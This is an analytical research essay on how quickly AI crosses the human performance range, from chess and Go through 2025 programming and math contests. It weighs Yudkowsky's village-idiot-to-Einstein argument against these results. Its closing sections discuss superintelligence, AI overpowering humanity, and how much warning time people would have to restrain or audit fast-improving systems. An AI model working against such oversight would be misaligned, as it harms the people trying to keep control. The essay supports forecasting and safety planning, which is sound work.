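A jump in investment probably explains much of the difference. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in October 2015. That is at least 600 times as many, or 2.8 OOMs, an increase that would have taken about nine years at the usual rate. Subtracting those years lowers the prediction to 29 years. The true jump may have been smaller, since other Go programs had sometimes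 used more than a laptop. AlphaGo's better algorithms also explain some of the difference.

### New methods for images

A new method started the ImageNet crossing. Every team in the 2010 and 2011 contests mislabelled at least 25% of the images. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* notes that the same would have been true in 2012 without AlexNet, a neural network that mislabelled only 16.4%.

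AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five untrained people on the task to set a human starting point. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet beat that median in 2012, and in 2015 a much deeper network had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for the better of the two trained annotators. If the starting point were the best of the five untrained people instead of the median, the crossing would begin in 2014 and last one year.

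Three years is almost the same as the standard example's 3.1 years, but partly by coincidence. *AI and compute* found that the largest training runs were growing about 10x a year at the time. At that rate, three years would cover 3 OOMs, so ImageNet could have been wider than the standard example and still taken no longer. Nobody has measured its width separately, so we can't use ImageNet to test the formula.

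Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Johnson compares programs with eye specialists in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. On average, specialists caught 82% of diseased cases and cleared 95% of healthy ones. A program from 1996 caught 88% and cleared 84%, so it missed less disease but raised about three times as many false alarms.

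For the next twenty years, no program matched the specialists on both measures. A 2007 program did worse than the 1996 program on both, although it was tested on different images. In 2016 a Google system reached 97.5% and 93.4%, on a par with the eight specialists in the same test. The 1996 and 2016 results are twenty years apart, whereas Johnson puts the crossing at about ten years.

Any forecast based on width alone does poorly here, because AI started just below expert level and still needed at least a decade. The formula fits this case only if the compute for retinal programs grew very slowly or the old methods had stopped improving with compute. The sudden improvement in 2016 suggests that the method was the main obstacle.

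### Programming contests

The recent crossings happened while frontier compute was growing quickly, which makes them a better test of the times predicted in earlier sections. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests and estimated where its models would have ranked:

| Model | Release | Rating | Percentile of human contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
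| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1673 | 89th |
| o3 (early version) | April 2025 | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI's models therefore went from a little above the median to the top 0.2% in seven months, a gain of about 2.6 SDs. The formula predicts that this gain would take 2.3 years, using the rate of 1 SD per OOM from the exam results and effective compute growth of 1.13 OOMs a year. So the models improved about four times as fast as predicted.

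The ratings are OpenAI's own, and an independent test gave lower ones for a related model. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) rated o4-mini-high, which OpenAI released on the same day as o3, between 1840 and 2235 depending on the type of contest. That is roughly the 93rd to 98th percentile on OpenAI's scale. The lowest rating came from contests open to all levels, whose problems usually require more original ideas. If 1840 is the fairest figure, the gain since o1-preview was only about 1.2 SDs, for which the formula would predict about a year. But o4-mini-high is a smaller model than o3, so its lower ratings don't show that OpenAI's rating for o3 was too high.

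Percentiles also depend heavily on who else competes. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the best high-school programmers. With its full strategy for choosing among solutions, the model reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces, but only the 49th at the olympiad.

By September 2025, AI had reached the top of university programming competition. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and an unreleased model solved the hardest one. The unreleased model also chose which answers to submit.

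OpenAI described its own methods, but the result has some outside support. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an official judge evaluated the submissions and that the system had the same five-hour limit as the students. Google's Gemini solved 10 problems, including one that, according to Google DeepMind (2025), no university team solved.

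The observed crossing time depends on which AI marks the start. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, a specialist system, ranked near the middle of the field on Codeforces in early 2022. Its successor AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile in late 2023, when general-purpose models were still far behind. Both systems generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and used hand-designed rules to pick the best.

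AlphaCode is the right starting point because it reached the bottom of the range first. The crossing from there to the ICPC took 3.6 years. If the best student team is 4 to 5 SDs above the median Codeforces contestant, the formula predicts 3.5 to 4.4 years. For general-purpose models alone, the crossing took one year.

### Mathematics contests

AI improved about as quickly at mathematics. Ryan Greenblatt's figures for Redwood Research show a gain of about 2 SDs on the AIME from o1-preview to o3. The gain took seven months, compared with a predicted 1.8 years.

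The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is much harder. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored one point below a gold medal. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, said the model worked under the same rules as the students, without tools or the internet. OpenAI evaluated the model itself, but Google's Gemini also reached gold that month.

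Gold goes to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, about 1.4 SDs above the median, so the formula predicts 1.2 years from median to gold. AI probably passed the median contestant between the 2023 and 2024 contests and reached gold between the 2024 and 2025 contests. The observed time could therefore be anything up to two years, which fits the prediction, but a yearly contest can't test it precisely. Some students also score above the gold cutoff, so gold isn't the top of the range.

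### Where the predictions were close

The table compares the crossings that have a usable width. The recent predictions assume 1 SD per OOM, with compute growing 4.5x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year.

| Skill | Dates | Human percentile | Predicted years | Observed years | Evidence for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | mid-1960s to 2006 | Average club player to above the best | 40 to 48 | about 40 | Independent ratings |
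| Go | before 1987 to 2017 | Beginner to best | 38, or 29 with a jump | more than 30 | Public matches |
| Programming, any AI | early 2022 to September 2025 | About 50th to above the best student team | 3.5 to 4.4 | 3.6 | OpenAI's account, official judge |
| Programming, general-purpose AI | September 2024 to September 2025 | 62nd to above the best student team | 3.3 to 4.2 | 1.0 | OpenAI's account, official judge |
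| Codeforces, OpenAI models | September 2024 to April 2025 | 62nd to 99.8th | 2.3 | 0.6 | OpenAI's simulation |
| AIME | September 2024 to April 2025 | Gain of about 2 SDs | 1.8 | 0.6 | OpenAI's results |
| IMO | 2023–24 to 2024–25 | 50th to about 92nd | 1.2 | 0 to 2 | OpenAI's evaluation |

For Go, the prediction starts at an intermediate amateur instead of a beginner.

The formula did best over long periods, in which fast and slow progress could average out. The close result for programming is encouraging, but it depends on an assumption about how far the best student team is above the median. If the team were only 3 SDs above, the prediction would fall to 2.7 years. The width could also be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the exams used to estimate it give such different values.

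The formula was least accurate for OpenAI's reasoning models, which progressed three to four times as fast as predicted. The likely reason is the tenfold jump in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3, and possibly another before it. Two such jumps, at about 1 SD each, would account for most of the gain on Codeforces and all of it on the AIME. But Greenblatt used these same results to estimate the gain per order of magnitude, so this explanation doesn't test the formula.

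A forecaster in September 2024 would have needed to know that the jump was coming, and could not have inferred it from the trend in total training compute. Raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress to 10x a year, which is plausible for programming and mathematics, cuts the Codeforces prediction only to 1.6 years, still more than twice the observed time.

Release delays and errors in human baselines could move the recent dates by months, which matters a great deal for a crossing that takes only seven months. But they can't explain why crossings took decades in games and a few years in contests.

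### Skills that AI hasn't finished crossing

Some skills have stayed inside the human range for much longer. After Google's result in diabetic retinopathy, some programs still couldn't match an expert. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on more than 300,000 images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. The first expert-level AI can therefore arrive years before typical products reach that level.

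Legal work may be another example. GPT-4 scored around the average for bar exam candidates in March 2023, but legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any job family in the 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues. That study pooled models of different ages, so the best model may have done better than the pooled result. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that AI crossed the profession's whole range of skill in three years.

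AI Impacts placed the robots of the mid-2010s somewhere in the slow, clumsy part of the human range for handling objects. It cited the roboticist Aaron Dollar's estimate that general robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level in 20 years. Robots have improved since then, but someone reading a list of successes could easily miss that a skill had stayed near the bottom of the range for a long time.

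### The bias in a list of finished crossings

A list of completed crossings includes only skills in which AI has already reached top expert level. Suppose AI reached the average human level at ten skills in October 2020, and the crossings take one year, two years and so on up to ten. The six crossings completed by October 2026 took an average of 3.5 years, compared with 5.5 years for all ten.

The bias is stronger for recent skills. A crossing that began in early 2022 has had less than five years to finish, while chess and Go programs have had more than half a century. Some of the apparent speed-up from decades to years therefore comes from comparing old crossings of every length with recent ones that had to be short to have finished by now.

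The choice of skills adds to the problem. In her 2013 study, Grace warned that the best-known problems might be the ones with unusually fast or slow progress, and that easily measured abilities may improve faster than vaguer ones. Programming and mathematics contests are easy to score, which also makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Companies have a reason to publicise the contests they win and keep quiet about the rest.

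Grace prefers competitions to accounts assembled after the results are known, and prefers problems singled out early to problems chosen after some progress has been made on them. By that standard, the ICPC and the IMO are better evidence than a company's simulated contests, though companies still decide when to enter and what to announce.

A forecaster can reduce the bias by listing each skill when AI first reaches the average human and keeping the unfinished ones in the data. In the example with ten skills, the four unfinished crossings count as "more than six years". The average of all ten is still unknown, but the median is 5.5 years because more than half have finished. Nobody has published such a list for the skills that language models entered in 2022 and 2023, so the one-to-four-year crossings in programming and mathematics are best read as the fast end of the range.

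## Judging the village-idiot-to-Einstein argument by the results

Where compute has grown quickly, AI has crossed the human range at some narrow skills in one to three years. Both critics and defenders of Yudkowsky's picture, which puts the village idiot next to Einstein, think this supports their side. Both can claim support because people have drawn separate conclusions from the picture about how much minds differ in design, how much work it takes to build them, and how long AI will take to get from one to the other.

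### What the texts claim

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein and the village idiot are far closer to each other in brain design than either is to a chimpanzee, because they have the same brain parts and perhaps a few minor genetic differences. He was arguing against people who put Einstein near the top of the scale of intelligence, such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who told him at a conference in 2006 that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky reserved that end of the scale for minds like a computer the size of Jupiter. He did not estimate how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

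Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper on self-improving AI, that once an AI began a run of self-improvements that didn't level off, the period before superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He pointed out that evolution had kept improving our ancestors' brains without each step taking ten times as long as the last. He also knew of no reason why better minds should suddenly become harder to build just above the human level. He had been more definite in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, predicting a jump in ability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

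Those predictions are about AI that improves itself, not about AI that crosses the human range while people do most of the research. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) connected the two ideas more closely. Bostrom suggested that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, and he compared AI to a train that might not slow down at Humanville Station. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that, for all we know, AI could reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level on 2 January.

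The design claim is that human minds differ little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. The effort claim is that a developer who can build a dull mind needs little extra work to build a brilliant one. The time claim is that AI will go from dull to brilliant in days, weeks or at most months. Someone can accept the design claim and reject the other two.

### Yudkowsky's concession

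In 2025 someone wrote online that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism", but replied that AI had covered it in about five years, less than 7% of its 75-year history. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

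Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, started a discussion of this reply. He had long considered the claim the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his allies being badly wrong about AI, and thought they had never publicly dealt with it. Adam Scholl objected that the 2008 essay was about how much room there is above human intelligence, and that recent progress had no bearing on that. Shlegeris accepted this and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris had understood him correctly, and that he, Yudkowsky, had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

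The essay doesn't make the time claim, but Yudkowsky, its author, believed something like it. A former employee of his institute recalled taking him to mean that AI would go within days, weeks or months from being almost useless at intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity.

Yudkowsky's figure of five years depends on when the crossing began. Five years before the exchange, in 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3. If AI reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o, in May 2024, the crossing had lasted less than two and a half years by October 2026. It still wasn't over then, because AI did worse than ordinary people at some kinds of work.

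### Years compared with days

The time claim would be true at today's pace only if the human range were extremely narrow. With compute growing 4.5x a year and algorithms improving 3x, effective compute grows by 1.13 OOMs a year:

| Crossing time | Width AI can cross (OOMs) | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.003 | 0.7% |
| One week | 0.02 | 5% |
| One month | 0.09 | 24% |
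| One year | 1.13 | 13.5x |
| Three years | 3.4 | about 2,500x |

At today's rate of growth in effective compute, AI could go from the level of an average person to Einstein's in a day only if matching Einstein took less than 1% more effective compute. Every estimate of the gap is far larger. The smallest, half an OOM from just below professional to the world's best at Go, would take about five months to cross. Crossing 2 OOMs in a month would require growth about 20 times as fast as today's.

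The evidence against a crossing of several months is weaker. In OpenAI's own simulation of competitive programming, its models went from slightly above the median contestant to the top 0.2% in seven months. A hundredfold jump in investment could also take AI across two orders of magnitude of training compute in one model generation.

Yudkowsky's prediction about self-improving AI is harder to test with past crossings, because people and new chips have driven most of the progress so far. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to break through into very fast growth, with few cases in between. AI now speeds up AI research somewhat but still depends heavily on outside help. Several more years of moderate speed-up would count against his view that this middle stage is narrow, while a sudden acceleration would support it.

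### How the yardstick changes the verdict

Three years is short for a field that is 75 years old. But Yudkowsky's 7% measures the human range against the calendar, and other yardsticks make the range look larger:

| Crossing | Size | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent narrow skills | 1 to 3 years | 75 years of AI research | 1 to 4% |
| Chess | about 40 years | 75 years of AI research | about half |
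| Standard example, by compute | 2 OOMs | 9 OOMs of growth in the largest runs since 2012 | about a fifth |
| Professional skill, by compute | 4 to 5 OOMs | 9 OOMs of growth in the largest runs since 2012 | about half |

The 9 orders of magnitude run from AlexNet, at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, to Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶. Counting from the 1950s would make the shares measured in compute smaller, but they still show that short crossing times come partly from fast growth in compute. If compute grew at the rate it did for chess programs, the standard example would take up 19% of the field's history. The crossing times therefore support the claim that AI passes through the human range quickly compared with how long it took to get there, but mostly for skills where it reached that range recently.

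Readers noticed the missing scale in 2008. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog that published the essay, Anna Salamon suggested that a graph of the effort needed to design a mind might look very different from a graph of what that mind can accomplish. The genetic differences between chimpanzees and people took far longer to evolve than the differences among people. But if the scale measures something like new technology invented, Einstein might be a long way from the village idiot.

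Yudkowsky called this a "fair point", though he doubted that the two graphs would differ as much as his readers thought. He said that a scale can make any gap look enormous if it counts something like how often a mind has invented general relativity. He also wanted to measure the ability behind an accomplishment, because if one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum, only the other would produce any physics.

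Another commenter thought the answer depended on the kind of thinking. Einstein and the village idiot both learned a language without effort as children, and both understand other people's motives, but they may differ far more in slow, deliberate reasoning. Most tests that compare AI with people measure deliberate reasoning, so they probably show a wider human range than a test of everyday understanding would.

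### A broad skill in place of a narrow one

Einstein also stands for general brilliance, which is much more than being the best at one contest. In the earlier example of a profession with five tasks, AI took 5.3 years to go from average human at the easiest task to top expert at the hardest. That is about 7% of 75 years, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure, but only by coincidence.

The time is much shorter if measured from when AI matches an average person at every task. In the same example, AI reaches that point after 3.5 years, having already matched the best people at three of the five tasks, and takes another 1.8 years to match them at the other two. Somebody who ignored AI until it matched an average person at every task would see it go from average to outstanding quite suddenly, but would have missed several years of progress.

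Some participants in the 2025 discussion believed this crossing hadn't begun. They thought AI working alone was still worse than the least capable people in many professions, although it might already beat the worst therapists and tutors. If so, the one to three years AI took in contests is weak evidence of how long general ability will take.

The village idiot is also less able than the average person, who marks the bottom of the human range here. By Davidson's conversion from brain size, starting at an IQ of 60 instead of 100 adds about 0.7 OOMs, or seven to eight months at the present pace.

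### Similar brains and the work of building them

The effort claim usually rests on the similarity of human brains. If a small change in design separates the dullest person from the brightest, the argument goes, developers should easily be able to make a similar change to an AI. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, objects that the brightest people may just have better copies of the same design.

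She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already done. An inventor building a car from scratch might expect it to match the fastest soon after it matches the slowest, but would still have to do that design work, which might take two centuries.

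Harmful mutations may impair human intelligence as the broken fuel tank impairs the car. New mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would vary in intelligence whether better minds were easy or hard to design. We can therefore infer little from this variation about how hard better minds are to design, unless the harm from a typical mutation happens to match the difficulty of a typical improvement. Grace also notes that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, yet AI passed the level of a dead person years ago, and that did not mean it was about to pass a living one.

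This removes a reason to expect the effort to be small, but it doesn't show that the effort is large. AI Impacts suggests evidence that would tell us more. For example, if people became much cleverer by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest that scaling up a mind makes a large difference.

Compute widths directly measure at least part of the effort. With algorithms held fixed, a training run with 100 times Grok 4's compute would cost about $49 billion, which is hard to call a minor adjustment.

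One defender of Yudkowsky's picture expects better algorithms to remove most of this compute requirement. In this defender's view, the resources used to build a model like GPT-5 are already enough to train a superintelligence, and people could discover how without help from superhuman AI. Algorithmic progress does point in that direction. If it continued at 3x a year with no growth in compute, AI would cross 2 OOMs in 4.2 years and 4 to 5 OOMs in roughly 8 to 10. But part of past progress came from methods that work better in larger runs, so progress on fixed compute would probably be slower.

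### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the evidence

Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he read Grace's evidence that AI had taken decades to cross the human range in games. He accepted that mutations could explain why people differ, but they didn't explain why AI should take so long to cross the gap between an average person and Einstein when the gap between a mouse and an average person seems immeasurably larger.

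He suggested that the brain may be bad at chess because it evolved for other things. He compared it to a powerful computer that can only run Minecraft. A child who needs a calculator has to build one out of blocks inside the game, and it manages only a few operations a second. A poor chess player may likewise be using very little of the brain's power, while a master has found a way to use much more. Chess ability would then vary widely even if people's brains were almost equally powerful. But driving uses vision and movement, which the brain did evolve to handle, and self-driving cars had also got stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

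Another possibility was that AI is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so its average falls inside the human range. Alexander thought this was true but was surprised that the average landed there so often. A reader, alexsloat, replied that people compare AI with humans only where both have a chance. Nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets. That seems a good explanation, and it means a list of human-AI contests will contain too many skills in which AI spent a long time near the human level.

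Alexander's last suggestion was that Yudkowsky's picture might be wrong. On an imaginary scale for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI improved steadily from zero and took five years to reach the chimpanzee, it would need another 45 to reach Einstein, mostly within the human range. He had used a similar scale in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), with rats at 10, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200. An AI climbing that scale from rat to Einstein at a constant speed would spend nearly three quarters of the time between the village idiot and Einstein. Both scales use invented numbers, so they show only that the slow crossings are consistent with a wide human range.

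A wide range is only partly reassuring, because developers who found the basic design for intelligence might still cross that range quickly. If evolution got from apes to people so quickly and created such a large range on the way, intelligence may be easy to increase once that design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admits that progress in chess engines and self-driving cars looked nothing like this.

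### Whether language models are a fair test

Several people in the 2025 discussion defended the time claim by arguing that language models are the wrong kind of AI to test it on. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, pointed out that these models learn mainly by imitating human writing. Developers can easily collect enough ordinary writing from the internet to reach a roughly human level, but examples of brilliant thinking are much harder to collect, so progress slows beyond that level. On this view, an AI that learned in another way might not slow down at all.

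Greenblatt replied that the measurements show no such slowdown. The length of software tasks that models can complete grew at least as fast after the rapid scaling of pretraining as before it. He said that performance rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute when developers use compute well. If the supply of human examples had been the main obstacle, that line should have bent near the human level.

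Ruthenis answered that the comparison was between different things. Pretraining takes a model from knowing nothing to a roughly human level in months, but going further takes years of human research. Yudkowsky had imagined one training process that went all the way to superintelligence. Go shows that both descriptions can be true. AlphaGo Zero covered the top of the human range in about a day of training, but Go programs had taken more than 30 years to cross the range. Alexander's one-day crossing is possible within a training run, but it would surprise the world only if no earlier AI had reached the lower level.

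A related defence is that language models make up for limited intelligence with enormous knowledge. People learn from far fewer examples than AIs do. For example, a person improves much more than an AI from playing a thousand games of chess. If extra knowledge raises performance more slowly than extra intelligence does, language models will cross the human range slowly even if the village idiot and Einstein are close in intelligence.

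Other participants doubted that knowledge and intelligence are so distinct. Human children differ from young chimpanzees largely in how readily they copy others, which suggests that much of human ability comes from absorbing knowledge. The comparison with games is also weak evidence, because developers have had little reason to make AI learn from a thousand games when it can easily play millions. But if the defence is right, current compute widths apply only to models that learn from huge amounts of data, and forecasters would need new ones for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person.

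### A new method that crosses faster

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might imitate the brain's methods of learning, expects AI that learns this way to replace language models. He thinks that once it does anything impressive that language models can't, getting to superintelligence might take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of further research. His main reason is that he believes the brain's learning method has a fairly simple core, and that an AI would achieve little until it had the whole core, and then a great deal.

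Greenblatt expects weaker versions to come first. Developers would probably combine them with language models or train them on human examples, which would spread the progress out. Evolution also works by small changes that usually each have to be useful, so an incomplete copy of the brain's method should have some value. Someone else in the discussion answered that this doesn't follow for people who copy a finished design. Inventors developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in.

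For a design that learns like AlphaGo Zero, Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human level to well above the best human would require 30 to 300 times more compute, or 1.5 to 2.5 OOMs. At the present growth rate, that would take 1.3 to 2.2 years. It could happen much faster if a developer moved all its language-model chips to the new method. This defence is the hardest to dismiss because it needs only a jump in investment like AlphaGo's.

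*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* gives another argument for a fast finish. Einstein achieved far more than his colleagues, though his brain didn't need three times the training of an ordinary physics professor's. Perhaps small improvements near the top of the human range produce very large gains in what a mind can do.

A commenter on the post replied that this confuses ability with being first. A physicist slightly ahead of everyone else finds whatever the others haven't found yet, so a small lead can produce a long list of discoveries. Another commenter suggested that evolution never tuned most people for abstract physics, which left room for large gains from small changes. Developers deliberately tune AI for such work, so similar gains may already be used up. Einstein's example is better evidence that the last part of a crossing could have large effects than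 that AI will cross it quickly.

### What a crossing of one to three years allows

The time available for a response is shorter than the crossing itself, because outsiders learn late that it has begun. Suppose they first see an AI at the bottom of the range seven months after its developer does, which was the delay between GPT-4's training and its release. If the danger begins as soon as any developer has an AI at the top, they have this much warning:

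| Crossing | Length | Warning after a seven-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard example, compute alone | 37 months | 30 months |
| With algorithms improving 3x a year | 22 months | 15 months |
| With AI doubling the pace of progress | 12 months | 5 months |
| Strong time claim | 1 month or less | none |

Fifteen months is enough time for several outside assessments the length of METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic, and for developers to change how they train and release later models. It isn't enough for work that takes three years, such as developing and testing a new safety method from scratch, so that work has to begin before AI reaches the average human level. With five months of warning, people would mostly have to rely on plans and powers that already existed.

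A slow crossing also changes which responses could work. Alexander expected that if AI moved gradually through the human range, people would have many AIs of similar ability and could adjust them until they cooperated. The main worry would then be who controlled them. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would be too fast for people to restrain an AI by reacting to its behavior, so its goals had to be right from the start. A crossing measured in years gives people a chance to learn from mistakes with weaker systems, provided the mistakes show up before AI reaches the top and aren't too serious to recover from.

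Economic change may not give early warning of expert-level AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued for gradual progress, expected very powerful AI to transform the economy some years before overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived. But if adoption takes 5 to 10 years and AI goes from average human to top expert in one to three, it could match the best people at a skill before most workplaces have changed much. Tests of the models would give an earlier signal.

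Some of those tests have to happen during training, because a single run can cross much of the range in days. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* recommends that developers track how fast a model improves as it trains and stop for an audit when it improves unusually quickly.
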